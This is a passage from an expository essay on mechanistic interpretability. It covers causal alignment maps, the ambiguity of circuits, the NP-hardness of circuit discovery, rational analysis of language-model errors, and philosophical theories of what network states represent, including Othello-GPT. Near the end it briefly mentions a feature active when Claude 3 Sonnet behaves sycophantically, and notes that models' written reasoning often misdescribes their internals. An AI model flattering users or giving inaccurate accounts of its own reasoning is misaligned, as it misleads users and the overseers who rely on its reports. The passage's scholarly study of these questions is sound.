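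A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the team also trained some maps. They compared three kinds: one that used the neurons as they are, a linear one that could rotate the axes, and a non-linear one that was itself a reversible neural network. They first tested a small three-layer network on a version of the problem with two pairs. With linear maps, the match with an algorithm that checks each pair separately was much worse in the third layer, which might suggest that the information is stored earlier. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

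They then tested Pythia language models on identifying indirect objects. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the names occur in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Only the two larger models they tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and matched it perfectly to models with random weights. Those models have learned nothing about names, so the perfect match can't be evidence that they run the algorithm. Probes have a similar problem when they find meaningful categories in an untrained network, but causal tests were supposed to be less prone to such false positives.

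By contrast, an algorithm that first copies one of the four inputs scored only about 50% with all three kinds of map. The team's further experiments suggest that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm. In practice, researchers using a particular map can't match every algorithm to the network, but the limit may come from the map rather than the network.

This brings back Putnam's problem in a form that Chalmers's reply doesn't solve. The maps pass counterfactual tests and give separate variables separate coordinates, but nothing limits how much of the computation they do themselves. Someone could use an equally powerful map to read good chess moves from the states of a rock, but the map would be computing the moves.

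### One network, several algorithms

Ambiguity remains even with simple maps. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Sutter and colleagues report that Méloux's team showed that many algorithms can match the same network. Sun and Toneva describe the result as a many-to-many relationship, in which one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

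A network with two neurons is enough to show how this happens. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. The first neuron adds the inputs. The second subtracts 1 from their sum and replaces a negative result with zero, so it is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is the first neuron minus twice the second, and a positive number means "yes". Here are two accounts of what it does:

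- **Logic:** the first neuron detects that at least one input is 1, the second detects that both are, and the network says "yes" to the first without the second.
- **Arithmetic:** the network adds two binary digits. The first neuron holds the total and the second holds the digit to carry. Subtracting twice the carry leaves the last digit of the answer.

Both accounts predict the result of every possible swap. They are compatible and differ in their level of detail, because the logical account treats totals of 1 and 2 as the same value. This resembles the dispute over whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm, except that here both descriptions apply to a single network.

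The ambiguity is more serious if the network has redundant neurons. Suppose we add two more neurons, one that detects the first input without the second and another that detects the second without the first, and add their activity to the output. If any output above 0.5 means "yes", either pair of neurons can do the task alone, and the pairs use different steps. Someone who found only one pair would have a circuit that reproduces every answer, but would be wrong to call it the network's algorithm. A description of either pair is true of that pair, but a complete explanation would include both.

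The standard criteria for circuits don't remove this ambiguity. Wang and colleagues required their indirect-object circuit to be faithful (it reproduces the behaviour), complete (it omits nothing important) and minimal (it contains nothing unnecessary). *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can meet the formal versions of all three criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. It also reports cases in which removing components makes an incomplete circuit count as complete.

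People who only want to predict and control a model may not mind having several good explanations. But the ambiguity matters to anyone who claims to have found the one algorithm a network runs, and it makes it harder to defend Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that each network has a unique ideal explanation.

### Ways to restrict the map

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. Researchers usually justify this by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information along directions in their activations. The hypothesis is plausible because each layer begins by multiplying and adding the activations it receives, so it can use such information directly. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps scored higher as the 410-million-parameter model got better at the indirect-object task, while sufficiently large non-linear maps scored almost perfectly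 from the start of training.

However, some information may not be stored linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such cases. Researchers who use only linear maps would miss this information, and they can't test whether storage is linear with a method that assumes it is. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so even this map may have learned part of the task.

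A linear map can also give a perfect score for the wrong reason. For example, a network that adds three numbers might have a layer of two neurons. One holds the total, which the network outputs unchanged. The other holds the first two numbers minus the third, and nothing later in the network uses it. For 1, 3, 5 the neurons hold 9 and −1, and for 4, 5, 6 they hold 15 and 3. A linear map can recover the sum of the first two numbers as half the neurons' sum, and the third number as half their difference. If we take 9 from the second input and keep 5 from the first, the map converts these back into 14 and 4. The network outputs 14, as it should if it still had to add the third number. But it has already finished adding, and the map depends on a neuron that doesn't affect the output. Removing that neuron from an ordinary run would expose the mistake, because the output wouldn't change. Aleksandar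 Makelov and colleagues warned of "interpretability illusions" in 2024, although other researchers have disputed their interpretation.

Researchers could penalize complex maps rather than ban them. If a simple map is enough, the map is less likely to be performing the computation itself. In the 410-million-parameter model, a non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and the linear map came close only at the end. This sequence shows that training made the variable easier to extract, which the eight-layer map's score alone could not show. But nobody knows how much extra accuracy should justify a more complex map. Researchers who used probes had the same argument for years and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it.

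Testing on new kinds of input addresses the problem more directly. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another, it scored low. This suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names, whereas a variable that records the order of the names should work for any names. The same kind of map did well on new examples that used names from the training set, so the choice of new inputs matters. A map that passes with new names might still fail on longer sentences or in another language.

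No finite set of inputs can fully settle whether a network runs an algorithm. A comment on *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that two systems can agree on every input in some range while an algorithm that matches one fails to match the other outside that range. Scientists face this problem whenever they generalise from evidence. The test is still worth using, but its results should state the range of inputs on which the algorithm passed.

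Sun and Toneva treat a good match as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model runs an algorithm. The restrictions work best together. A convincing case would use a simple map that works on new kinds of input but fails on the same network with random weights, and the algorithm would place substantial constraints on the intermediate steps.

### The cost of finding a circuit

All this assumes that researchers have a candidate to test. Without one, they have to search the network for a circuit. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but there are about 2 × 10⁴³ ways to choose a set of them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether any method could avoid searching through so many.

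They treated each question about circuits as a computational problem. A typical problem is to take a network, an input and a number u, and find a set of at most u neurons that produces the network's output on that input when all the other neurons are off. They proved that this problem and many of its variants are NP-hard. No known method is sure to solve an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

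Adolfi and colleagues showed that many of the questions remain hard even for networks with few layers, and even when an approximate answer would do. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get as close to the smallest size as one likes. Some questions are even harder, such as global ones, which concern circuits that must agree with the network on all possible inputs, rather than local ones, which concern only a given input. This difference helps explain why a circuit can look faithful in an experiment and fail elsewhere.

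More modest questions can be answered efficiently. For example, we can efficiently find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is enough to produce the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it, but may also include neurons that it doesn't need. To find one, we can start with the whole network and switch off neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks, which must happen at some step if the behaviour disappears with every neuron off. The circuit just before that step still works, and the neuron removed at that step is essential to it. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 tests, whereas finding the smallest circuit by trying every set could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

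*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had reached similar conclusions about abstract models of biological circuits. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) connected such results to the old dispute over whether to study minds through their parts or their functions. If searching from the bottom up takes this much computation, researchers have a practical reason to start with a hypothesis about the task, as Marr recommended. But the hypothesis only helps if it is roughly right, and testing it still requires an alignment map.

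It is less clear how far these results limit explanation in practice. They concern the worst case, and training may produce networks whose structure makes circuits easier to find. The proofs are also about multi-layer perceptrons and treat each neuron as a separate part. Adolfi and colleagues think the worst case is still a useful guide, because existing search methods often disagree with each other and find unfaithful circuits. This is some evidence that the problem is hard in practice, but poor methods could produce the same disagreements even if it were easy.

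The results most undermine claims about everything a network contains, such as the claim that a circuit is the smallest possible or that it works on every input. For example, in the completeness test for the indirect-object circuit, a search found sets of heads that broke the circuit, which was enough to show a flaw, but an unsuccessful search wouldn't have shown that no such sets exist. Claims about what a particular part does are much easier to check. Wang and colleagues could test whether the S-Inhibition heads pass on a position by changing that signal and running the model again, without knowing whether their circuit was the smallest possible.

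## Explaining why a network computes what it does

A computational-level theory can supply the hypothesis that guides a search for circuits. For a trained network, such a theory would identify the function the network computes and explain why this function suits the training problem. "It predicts the next token" isn't enough, because it is true of every language model, including bad ones, and leaves out the structure of the text, which determines what a good prediction is.

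### Rational analysis

Around 1990, the psychologist John Anderson turned this kind of explanation into a procedure, which he called rational analysis:

1. Specify the system's goals.
2. Describe the environment in which it pursues them.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on its computing.
4. Work out the best behaviour for those goals, that environment and those limits.
5. Compare this with what the system does.
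6. Revise the assumptions and repeat.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year. It should need a good memory for places to find them again, and it does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on stored seeds. The paper then applies the same reasoning to language models, where the goal is the training task, the environment is the training text, and the limits come from the architecture.

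Anderson had to infer what human memory is for. Ku and colleagues point out that an analysis of a neural network can start from something people understand well, because engineers choose the training objective. The last step of rational analysis, revising the assumptions, is a weakness in both fields because repeated revision can make nearly any behaviour look optimal. A rational analysis is most convincing when it predicts something nobody has looked for yet.

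### Why GPT-4 counted to 30 better than to 29

McCoy and colleagues derived such a prediction from next-word training. A model trained this way has to find the most probable output for its input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common that output is in general. If a task has only one right answer, the first factor should determine the output. But a network never learns that factor perfectly, so several outputs remain possible, and the second factor favours the common ones. McCoy and colleagues claim that the problem has this form, so a system that solves it fairly well should behave accordingly. They don't claim that a model calculates the two factors.

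Suppose a model counts the letters in a list but could be off by one. The right number fits with a strength of 0.6 and its neighbour with a strength of 0.4. Suppose also that 30 is four times as common in text as 29. (These numbers are invented.)

| Letters in the list | Weight for "29" | Weight for "30" | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 27% |
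| 30 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 86% |

The real difference was even larger. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when a list had 30 letters and 17% when it had 29. To check that size didn't explain this, McCoy and colleagues compared common numbers with less common ones just above and below them, and GPT-4 did much better on the common ones.

The same thing happened with simple ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. For example, it changed "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own". With a shift of 10, which is rare online and GPT-4 had hardly learned, it once produced the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Bayes' rule would suggest this, because the worse GPT-4 is at decoding a cipher,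 the more its answer should depend on how common a sentence is. But some errors don't fit this explanation. GPT-4 once replaced "decision" with the less common word "decryption", probably because the instructions had mentioned a cipher.

### What later models do

OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that it did much better than earlier models but still decoded only 47% of the least probable messages, compared with 92% of the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

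Counting short lists is no longer hard. According to *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy at 4 billion parameters and 100% at 9 billion. Because the larger model made no mistakes, we can't tell from its accuracy whether it prefers common answers.

The frequency of numbers in training data explains less than one might expect about why models newer than GPT-4 miscount when they do. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models from 2024 and 2025 the same lists of 3 to 15 items. One Qwen 2.5 model correctly counted every list of 10 common words but only 5% of such lists with 11 items, because it tends to give a nearby even number instead of an odd one. Llama counted too low. OLMo's errors clustered on a few mid-range numbers, and the frequency of numbers in a sample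 of its training documents didn't explain which ones. When the models were wrong, a probe could usually read the true count from their activations, so the mistake seems to happen after they count. All seven learned to predict the next token, so that objective alone can't explain why they fail in different ways.

In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026), the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 also varied by 41 percentage points with the type of item it counted, such as cities, chemicals or emojis. McCoy and colleagues predicted a weaker effect from uncommon inputs, which might account for some of this variation.

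Researchers can now measure a model's preferences separately from its response to evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, so any consistent preference had to come from the model. One model strongly preferred a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. If researchers measured such preferences first, they could predict a model's errors without guessing what was common in its training data.

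### Predicting the shape of activations

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning as the counting prediction, but to predict a network's internal activations rather than its answers. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, in which a hidden state changes at random and the current state affects which symbol appears.

In a simple example, there are three hidden states and three letters, A, B and C. At each step the state stays the same with a probability of 0.8 and changes to each of the others with a probability of 0.1. It then produces its own letter with a probability of 0.8 and each of the other letters with a probability of 0.1. An ideal observer who sees only the letters updates its belief about each state like this:

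new belief in a state = (chance of now being in that state × chance that it produces the letter) ÷ total for all the states

Here are the observer's beliefs if the letters are A and then B:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After seeing A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After allowing for a change of state | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| After seeing B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

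For the last row, the observer multiplies 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17 by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which gives 0.066, 0.136 and 0.017. It then divides each product by their total, 0.219. If the letters had come in the other order, the beliefs would be 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. A good predictor therefore has to keep track of the order as well as the letters.

Because the three beliefs add up to 1, each set of beliefs is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Every new letter moves the point. For one of the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. Nobody would expect to find this fractal in a network without having worked out the ideal solution. The team found it by fitting a linear map from the transformer's activations to the ideal beliefs. The fractal was missing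 before training and became sharper as training went on.

Another of their processes repeats a cycle of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a network that only had to predict the next bit could discard the first bit's value at that point. The transformer still represented whether the first bit was 0 or 1, although the team had to combine activations from several layers to see this. This makes sense for a transformer, because its computation at later tokens can use what it computed at earlier ones.

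A linear map shows only that the information is present. Better evidence that networks use it comes from a 2025 study by Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues. An ideal observer updates its beliefs one letter at a time, but an attention layer adds up information from all the earlier letters at once. The team worked out how to approximate the ideal update under this restriction. In the example above, any lean towards one state shrinks to 70% of its size with each step, so the weight on an older letter should fall by about the same factor for each step back. Trained transformers had the predicted attention patterns. At an intermediate stage, they also had the predicted geometry, which differs from the geometry of the exact beliefs.

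This is the most complete link so far between why a network computes something and the circuit that computes it, because the theory of the task and the limits of the architecture together predict what the circuit's parts do. But the prediction depends on knowing the process that generates the data, and no one can write down the hidden states behind ordinary text.

### When a model memorises and when it generalises

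Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used rational analysis to explain how transformers learn from examples in their prompts. Suppose a model trains on flips of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Each prompt contains flips of one coin, and the model has to predict the next flip. There are two sensible strategies:

- **Memorising:** work out which of the two familiar coins this is. After heads, heads, tails, the first coin has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and the second has a likelihood of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. If both coins were equally common in training, the chance of heads is 70%.
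- **Generalising:** treat every bias as equally likely at first and estimate it from the flips. The chance of heads is then (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 60%.

Memorising gives better predictions for the training coins but does badly with new ones. Given a fair coin, a memoriser would eventually treat it as the second training coin and predict heads 20% of the time, however many flips it saw, while a generaliser would approach 50%.

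Researchers had already observed transformers using both strategies, and sometimes moving from generalising to memorising during training. Wurgaft and colleagues explained this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Leaving out some fitted exponents, their rule is

preference for memorising = amount of training × its advantage in accuracy − its extra complexity

Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs memorising's advantage in accuracy, so the model generalises. That advantage adds up with each training example until the model switches to memorising. Having more tasks delays the switch because there is more to memorise, and because a large collection of familiar tasks is a better guide to tasks in general, which reduces the advantage of memorising. Suppose memorising 100 tasks adds a complexity of 100 and has an advantage of 0.1 per training example. The switch then comes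 after 1,000 examples. With 200 tasks, an added complexity of 200 and an advantage of 0.05, it comes after 4,000. The team predicted that the delay would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and found that it did.

Without using the weights, their model closely predicted transformers' outputs throughout training. The tasks included linear regression and predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns. A single mechanism could produce the same mixture of answers, so the close fit doesn't show that the networks contain two separate strategies. The team also chose the two candidate strategies themselves, and nobody has a list of candidates for most tasks in ordinary text.

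### Why networks add with waves

Depen Morwani and colleagues (2023) used the margin to explain why circles appear in networks that learn modular addition. The margin is the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong one, relative to the size of the weights. In the one-hidden-layer networks they analysed, when the training objective includes a very small penalty on the size of the weights, the weights that best satisfy it also have the largest possible margin. They proved that reaching this margin requires each neuron to respond to a wave of a single frequency and the network as a whole to use every frequency.

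The second result is easy to derive. Suppose a network divides a total weight of 1 among its frequencies, so that an answer that is wrong by d scores

c₁ cos(2πd/p) + c₂ cos(4πd/p) + …

where p is the modulus, a prime number, and each c is the weight of one frequency. The right answer, with d = 0, scores 1. For any frequency, the cosines of all p possible answers add up to zero, so the p − 1 wrong answers have an average score of −1/(p − 1). The best wrong answer can't score below that average, and it can equal it only if all the wrong answers tie. That happens only when every frequency has the same weight. For a modulus of 113, using them all gives the right answer a lead of about 1.009, while a single frequency gives it a lead of 0.0015.

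This probably explains why McCracken and colleagues' simplest networks use nearly every available frequency, a question they left open. It doesn't explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five. The transformer's architecture and training may favour different solutions, or its training may have stopped short of the largest margin. The proof identifies the best weights but doesn't establish that training finds them, although the team's experiments came close.

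### The case for a mechanics of learning

Morwani and colleagues' explanation refers to the training procedure as well as the task, because many other sets of weights would also get every sum right. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) think that a general theory of training is possible and propose calling it learning mechanics. Such a theory would let researchers calculate how the data, architecture and learning rule change a network's weights during training, as physicists calculate how forces move an object.

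They cite several kinds of evidence that this theory is emerging. Mathematicians can fully solve some simplified networks, and others become simple in the limit of infinite width. Simple formulas describe how performance improves with scale. Different networks also often learn similar representations. Researchers have the unusual advantage of knowing the exact equations of training and being able to measure every weight, but the complexity of the interactions makes the work difficult.

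Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be the "physics" of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its "biology". They hope it will identify the relevant variables and organising principles of large models and give interpretability firmer foundations. This would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict features before looking for them, as they can use margin maximisation for modular addition. But the theory they describe is mostly about overall statistics, such as a network's average error, and they say describing everything shouldn't be its goal. It might explain why language models in general develop attention heads that copy earlier tokens, but it seems unlikely to explain why GPT-2 small has three Name Mover heads.

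### When later training changes the goal

All this assumes that researchers know the goal, but developers now usually follow next-token training with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn a higher reward. This second stage can matter a great deal. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), transformers trained with both stages were better at telling whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd number of 1s than those trained only on next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues left later training out of their 2023 analysis because the first stage was much longer. After studying o1, they concluded that a complete analysis must cover every kind of optimisation a system has gone through.

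In one common case, the two goals combine neatly. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the ideal result then has the same form as Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.25. The right answer's weight rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A right answer that had a probability of 20% before training would rise to 93%, but one that had a probability of 1% would rise to only 36%. So even an ideally trained model would still favour answers that were probable before training, much as o1 did.

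The formula doesn't answer this objection in every case, because some developers use a weak penalty or none, and companies seldom publish their rewards. Outsiders who don't know the reward would have to infer the goal from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They can still analyse small models they train themselves, but the objection is serious for the most capable commercial models.

### Networks that fall short of the ideal

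Even with a clear goal, a network may not come close to the best solution. GPT-4 systematically broke the rules of probability when it estimated the probabilities of related events, such as an event and its opposite. Ku and colleagues reply that an ideal solution is useful even when a system only roughly approximates it, because the differences show what needs explaining at other levels. For instance, models made almost perfectly rational choices between gambles when they reasoned step by step, but without such reasoning their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. This suggests that the models answering without step-by-step reasoning had the right goal but too little computation.

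The reply works only if someone can explain the differences independently. Otherwise, "the network is ideal apart from its limits" would be true of any network. Piotrowski and colleagues met this standard by using how attention works to derive how the network's beliefs differ from ideal ones.

Another difficulty is that the training objective rewards good predictions only on the training data, so two solutions can do almost equally well there and differ elsewhere. With enough training coins, the memoriser and the generaliser would be nearly tied on familiar coins, and the objective alone wouldn't determine how a model treats a new one. Wurgaft and colleagues had to add an assumption about complexity, which is really an assumption about how networks learn.

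### Behaviour without a function

James McClelland and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2010, arguing that much of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. In their view, it emerges from many small adjustments to connections, and a tidy account of the problem it solves may be only approximate or misleading.

One of their examples is that children learn broad distinctions, such as plants and animals, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. Simple neural networks do the same. Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed in 2019 that this order follows from the mathematics of training, so it can be explained without assuming that it is useful. In a network whose layers only multiply and add, the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength in the data. If the difference between plants and animals is twice as strong as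 the difference between birds and fish, the network learns the first in about half the time.

McClelland and colleagues are probably right that some behaviour has no function. Another example may be a language model that gives a nearby even number even though its activations contain the true count. Their objection means that rational analysis can't be a complete method, but it doesn't count against the cases where researchers used it to make new predictions that proved correct. The example of plants and animals also suggests that behaviour without a function can still have a general explanation, of the kind Simon and colleagues hope for.

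### A measure is not a theory

Psychologists who study reading often use a measure called surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with 1/64 has 6 bits. Surprising words take longer to read. Many researchers now take the probabilities from language models, and they often describe the result as a computational-level theory of how people understand sentences.

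Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) disagree in *surprisal is Not a Theory*. They compared three models and found that GPT-2 and Pythia gave very similar final probabilities, with a correlation of 0.92, but reached them differently. Pythia's probabilities for the words people expected rose gradually from layer to layer, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the end. So researchers who treat the models as interchangeable are combining several accounts of how prediction works.

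By itself, this doesn't refute a computational-level theory, since such a theory is supposed to allow for different algorithms. Their stronger complaint is that researchers often pick whichever model best fits the reading times, without a reason to expect that it would. They mention a popular set of reading times that turned out to be misaligned with the text by one word. Surprisal had seemed to fit these data well, even though researchers were matching each word's surprisal with the reading time of its neighbour. Anyone with a theory of why a word takes effort to read should have found that good fit suspicious.

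The same criticism applies to a network's training loss, which for a language model is the average surprisal of the next token. A low loss shows that a model predicts well, but not what information about the text those predictions require. Shai and colleagues started from the loss, then explained the network by working out which beliefs about the hidden states would produce the best predictions. Their explanation could have failed if the activations had formed a different pattern.

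## Whether circuits can show what a network represents or believes

Shai and colleagues found the beliefs of an ideal observer in a transformer's activations. To say that the transformer itself believed the hidden state was probably B is a further claim. Explanations of cognition usually cite beliefs and desires, such as when someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. A circuit diagram contains only components and signals, so anyone who wants to explain a network this way has to say what makes an internal state stand for something outside it.

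### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Iwan Williams that researchers use "feature" for both. For example, "feature" can refer to a direction in activation space, which is a vehicle, or to the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a content.

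Moving between the two senses can lead to mistakes. Templeton and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to extract millions of features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and another was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy. The sycophancy feature may therefore accompany sycophancy, or even cause it, without representing it.

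The distinction between a representation's content and its vehicle also separates two research questions. The first is what a network represents, such as whether language models represent things in the world or only patterns among words. The second is what carries a given content, such as a single neuron or a direction across many neurons.

### What makes a state represent something

Suppose an image classifier learns from photographs in which every cow stands on grass, and one of its units responds equally to cows and to grass. The main theories of content disagree about what this unit represents.

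| What fixes the content | Evidence needed from a network | What the unit represents |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what the state responds to | Find what activates the state, using examples that separate the candidates | Cows or grass, since either activates it |
| Use: what later processes do with the state | Change the state and see whether the behaviour suits the proposed content | Cows, if it makes the network answer "cow" |
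| Success: what the state had to track for the system to do its task well | Show that training favoured the state because tracking that thing improved the score | Cows, because "cow" was the right answer only when there was one |

The theory based on causes has trouble explaining mistakes. If a state represents whatever activates it, a unit that activates for an empty field isn't making a mistake. Defenders of the theory usually count only the causes that operated under normal conditions or during learning, but that doesn't help here because every training photograph contained both cows and grass. Theories based on use work better for abstract ideas such as democracy, though they often leave several candidates for what a state represents. Chalmers notes that many philosophers now combine causes and use. The theory based on success explains mistakes best, since a state can fail to do what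 training selected it for, but applying it requires evidence about the network's history as well as its current behaviour.

There is evidence about both what activates the bridge feature and how the model uses it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that the feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, but only weakly to similar bridges. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that activating the feature makes the model talk about the bridge. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the feature to get facts about the bridge right, which is what a concept of the bridge is for.

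### A board that the model never saw

The best-studied test case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. They trained it on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", from Othello, a game in which players trap and flip each other's discs on a board of 64 squares. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it predicted legal moves reliably, even in the quarter of possible games that begin with an opening the team had left out of its training. Since a single move can flip discs in several directions, a list of past moves doesn't directly show who owns each disc now.

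Li's team trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but non-linear ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. As with non-linear alignment maps, some of that success could come from the probe rather than the model. Beckmann and Queloz give the sceptic's comparison with a climate model, which may have no variable for jet streams even though a classifier could find jet streams in its numbers.

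Nanda and other researchers then found a simpler code. They trained linear probes to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the probes were almost perfectly accurate. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse how it reads this code after every move. Both teams also edited the board in the model's activations by changing a disc's colour or erasing it. The model then predicted moves that were legal only on the edited board.

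In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules. One updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Others detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Some neurons track how far the game has gone and favour edge squares in its later stages. Nanda's team had already noticed that the model seemed to depend less on its board state in the last few moves.

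If what causes a state determines what it represents, the model represents the board position, because its activations track every square. But the position follows logically from the list of moves, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a complicated fact about the moves. Many of the training games were random sequences generated by a computer, with no physical board, so the model represents at most a position in a game, not discs on a table.

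If what an internal state represents depends on how the network uses it, the edits are strong evidence that the network represents the board for most of the game. Near the end, if the network selects its move using shortcuts, the encoded board state no longer functions as a representation, even if a probe can still decode it.

The theory based on success also favours a board representation. In randomly generated games, the model can do no better than work out which moves are legal, and that depends on the position. A further test would be to check whether the model's illegal moves would have been legal on the board that its activations encode. If so, a mistake about the board explains them.

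The local rules are compatible with the model having a board representation, since some of them write to the board state and others read from it. A person could likewise keep an accurate scoreboard by following a long list of special cases. But the local rules are evidence against the stronger claim that the model has learned the general rule for flipping discs.

Some philosophers look instead for a structural match between representations and what they represent. Beckmann and Queloz found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, so a two-dimensional plot of them resembles the board. However, Li's team had seen a similar but weaker pattern in probes trained on random transformations of the moves. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from the probing method, and nobody has shown that the model uses it.

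### From features to propositions

Chalmers thinks interpretability should aim to recover propositional attitudes. Each consists of a proposition, which can be true or false, such as "the disc on D6 is mine", and a stance towards it. Believing that it will rain, wanting it to rain and thinking rain 25% likely are three attitudes to one proposition. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win, and then the goal of making that move.

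Chalmers allows these attitudes to be less demanding than human ones. A thermostat represents the current temperature and aims for a target temperature, and he counts both as attitudes in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind.

Unlike such a log, a list of active features doesn't show how concepts combine. If features for Greg, Maria, Italy and France are all active, the list doesn't show who lives where. A 2024 method by Feng and colleagues makes some progress by finding the names and countries in a model's activations, then reading which ones the model has linked. But researchers have to choose in advance which kinds of proposition to look for. A feature list also doesn't show whether the system believes a proposition or has it as a goal. Either could be true of a system that represents banks denying loans to a certain group, and the two cases call for very different responses.

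Chalmers names several other obstacles:

- **Checking:** researchers can train a probe for a proposition only if they know when it is true, which is easy in Othello and hard in ordinary life.
- **Goals:** probes find belief-like states, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals or probabilities.
- **Reports:** a model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, but it often misdescribes or omits what happens inside the model.
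- **Environment:** on many theories, content depends partly on the system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different liquid fills the oceans and people call it "water". Their brains could match ours, yet their beliefs would be about the other liquid. No circuit could reveal this difference, so researchers would need facts about the surroundings or would have to settle for contents such as "the clear liquid around here".

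Editing experiments show that a stored association can differ greatly from a belief. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't complete the sentence with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally make the connection in both directions.

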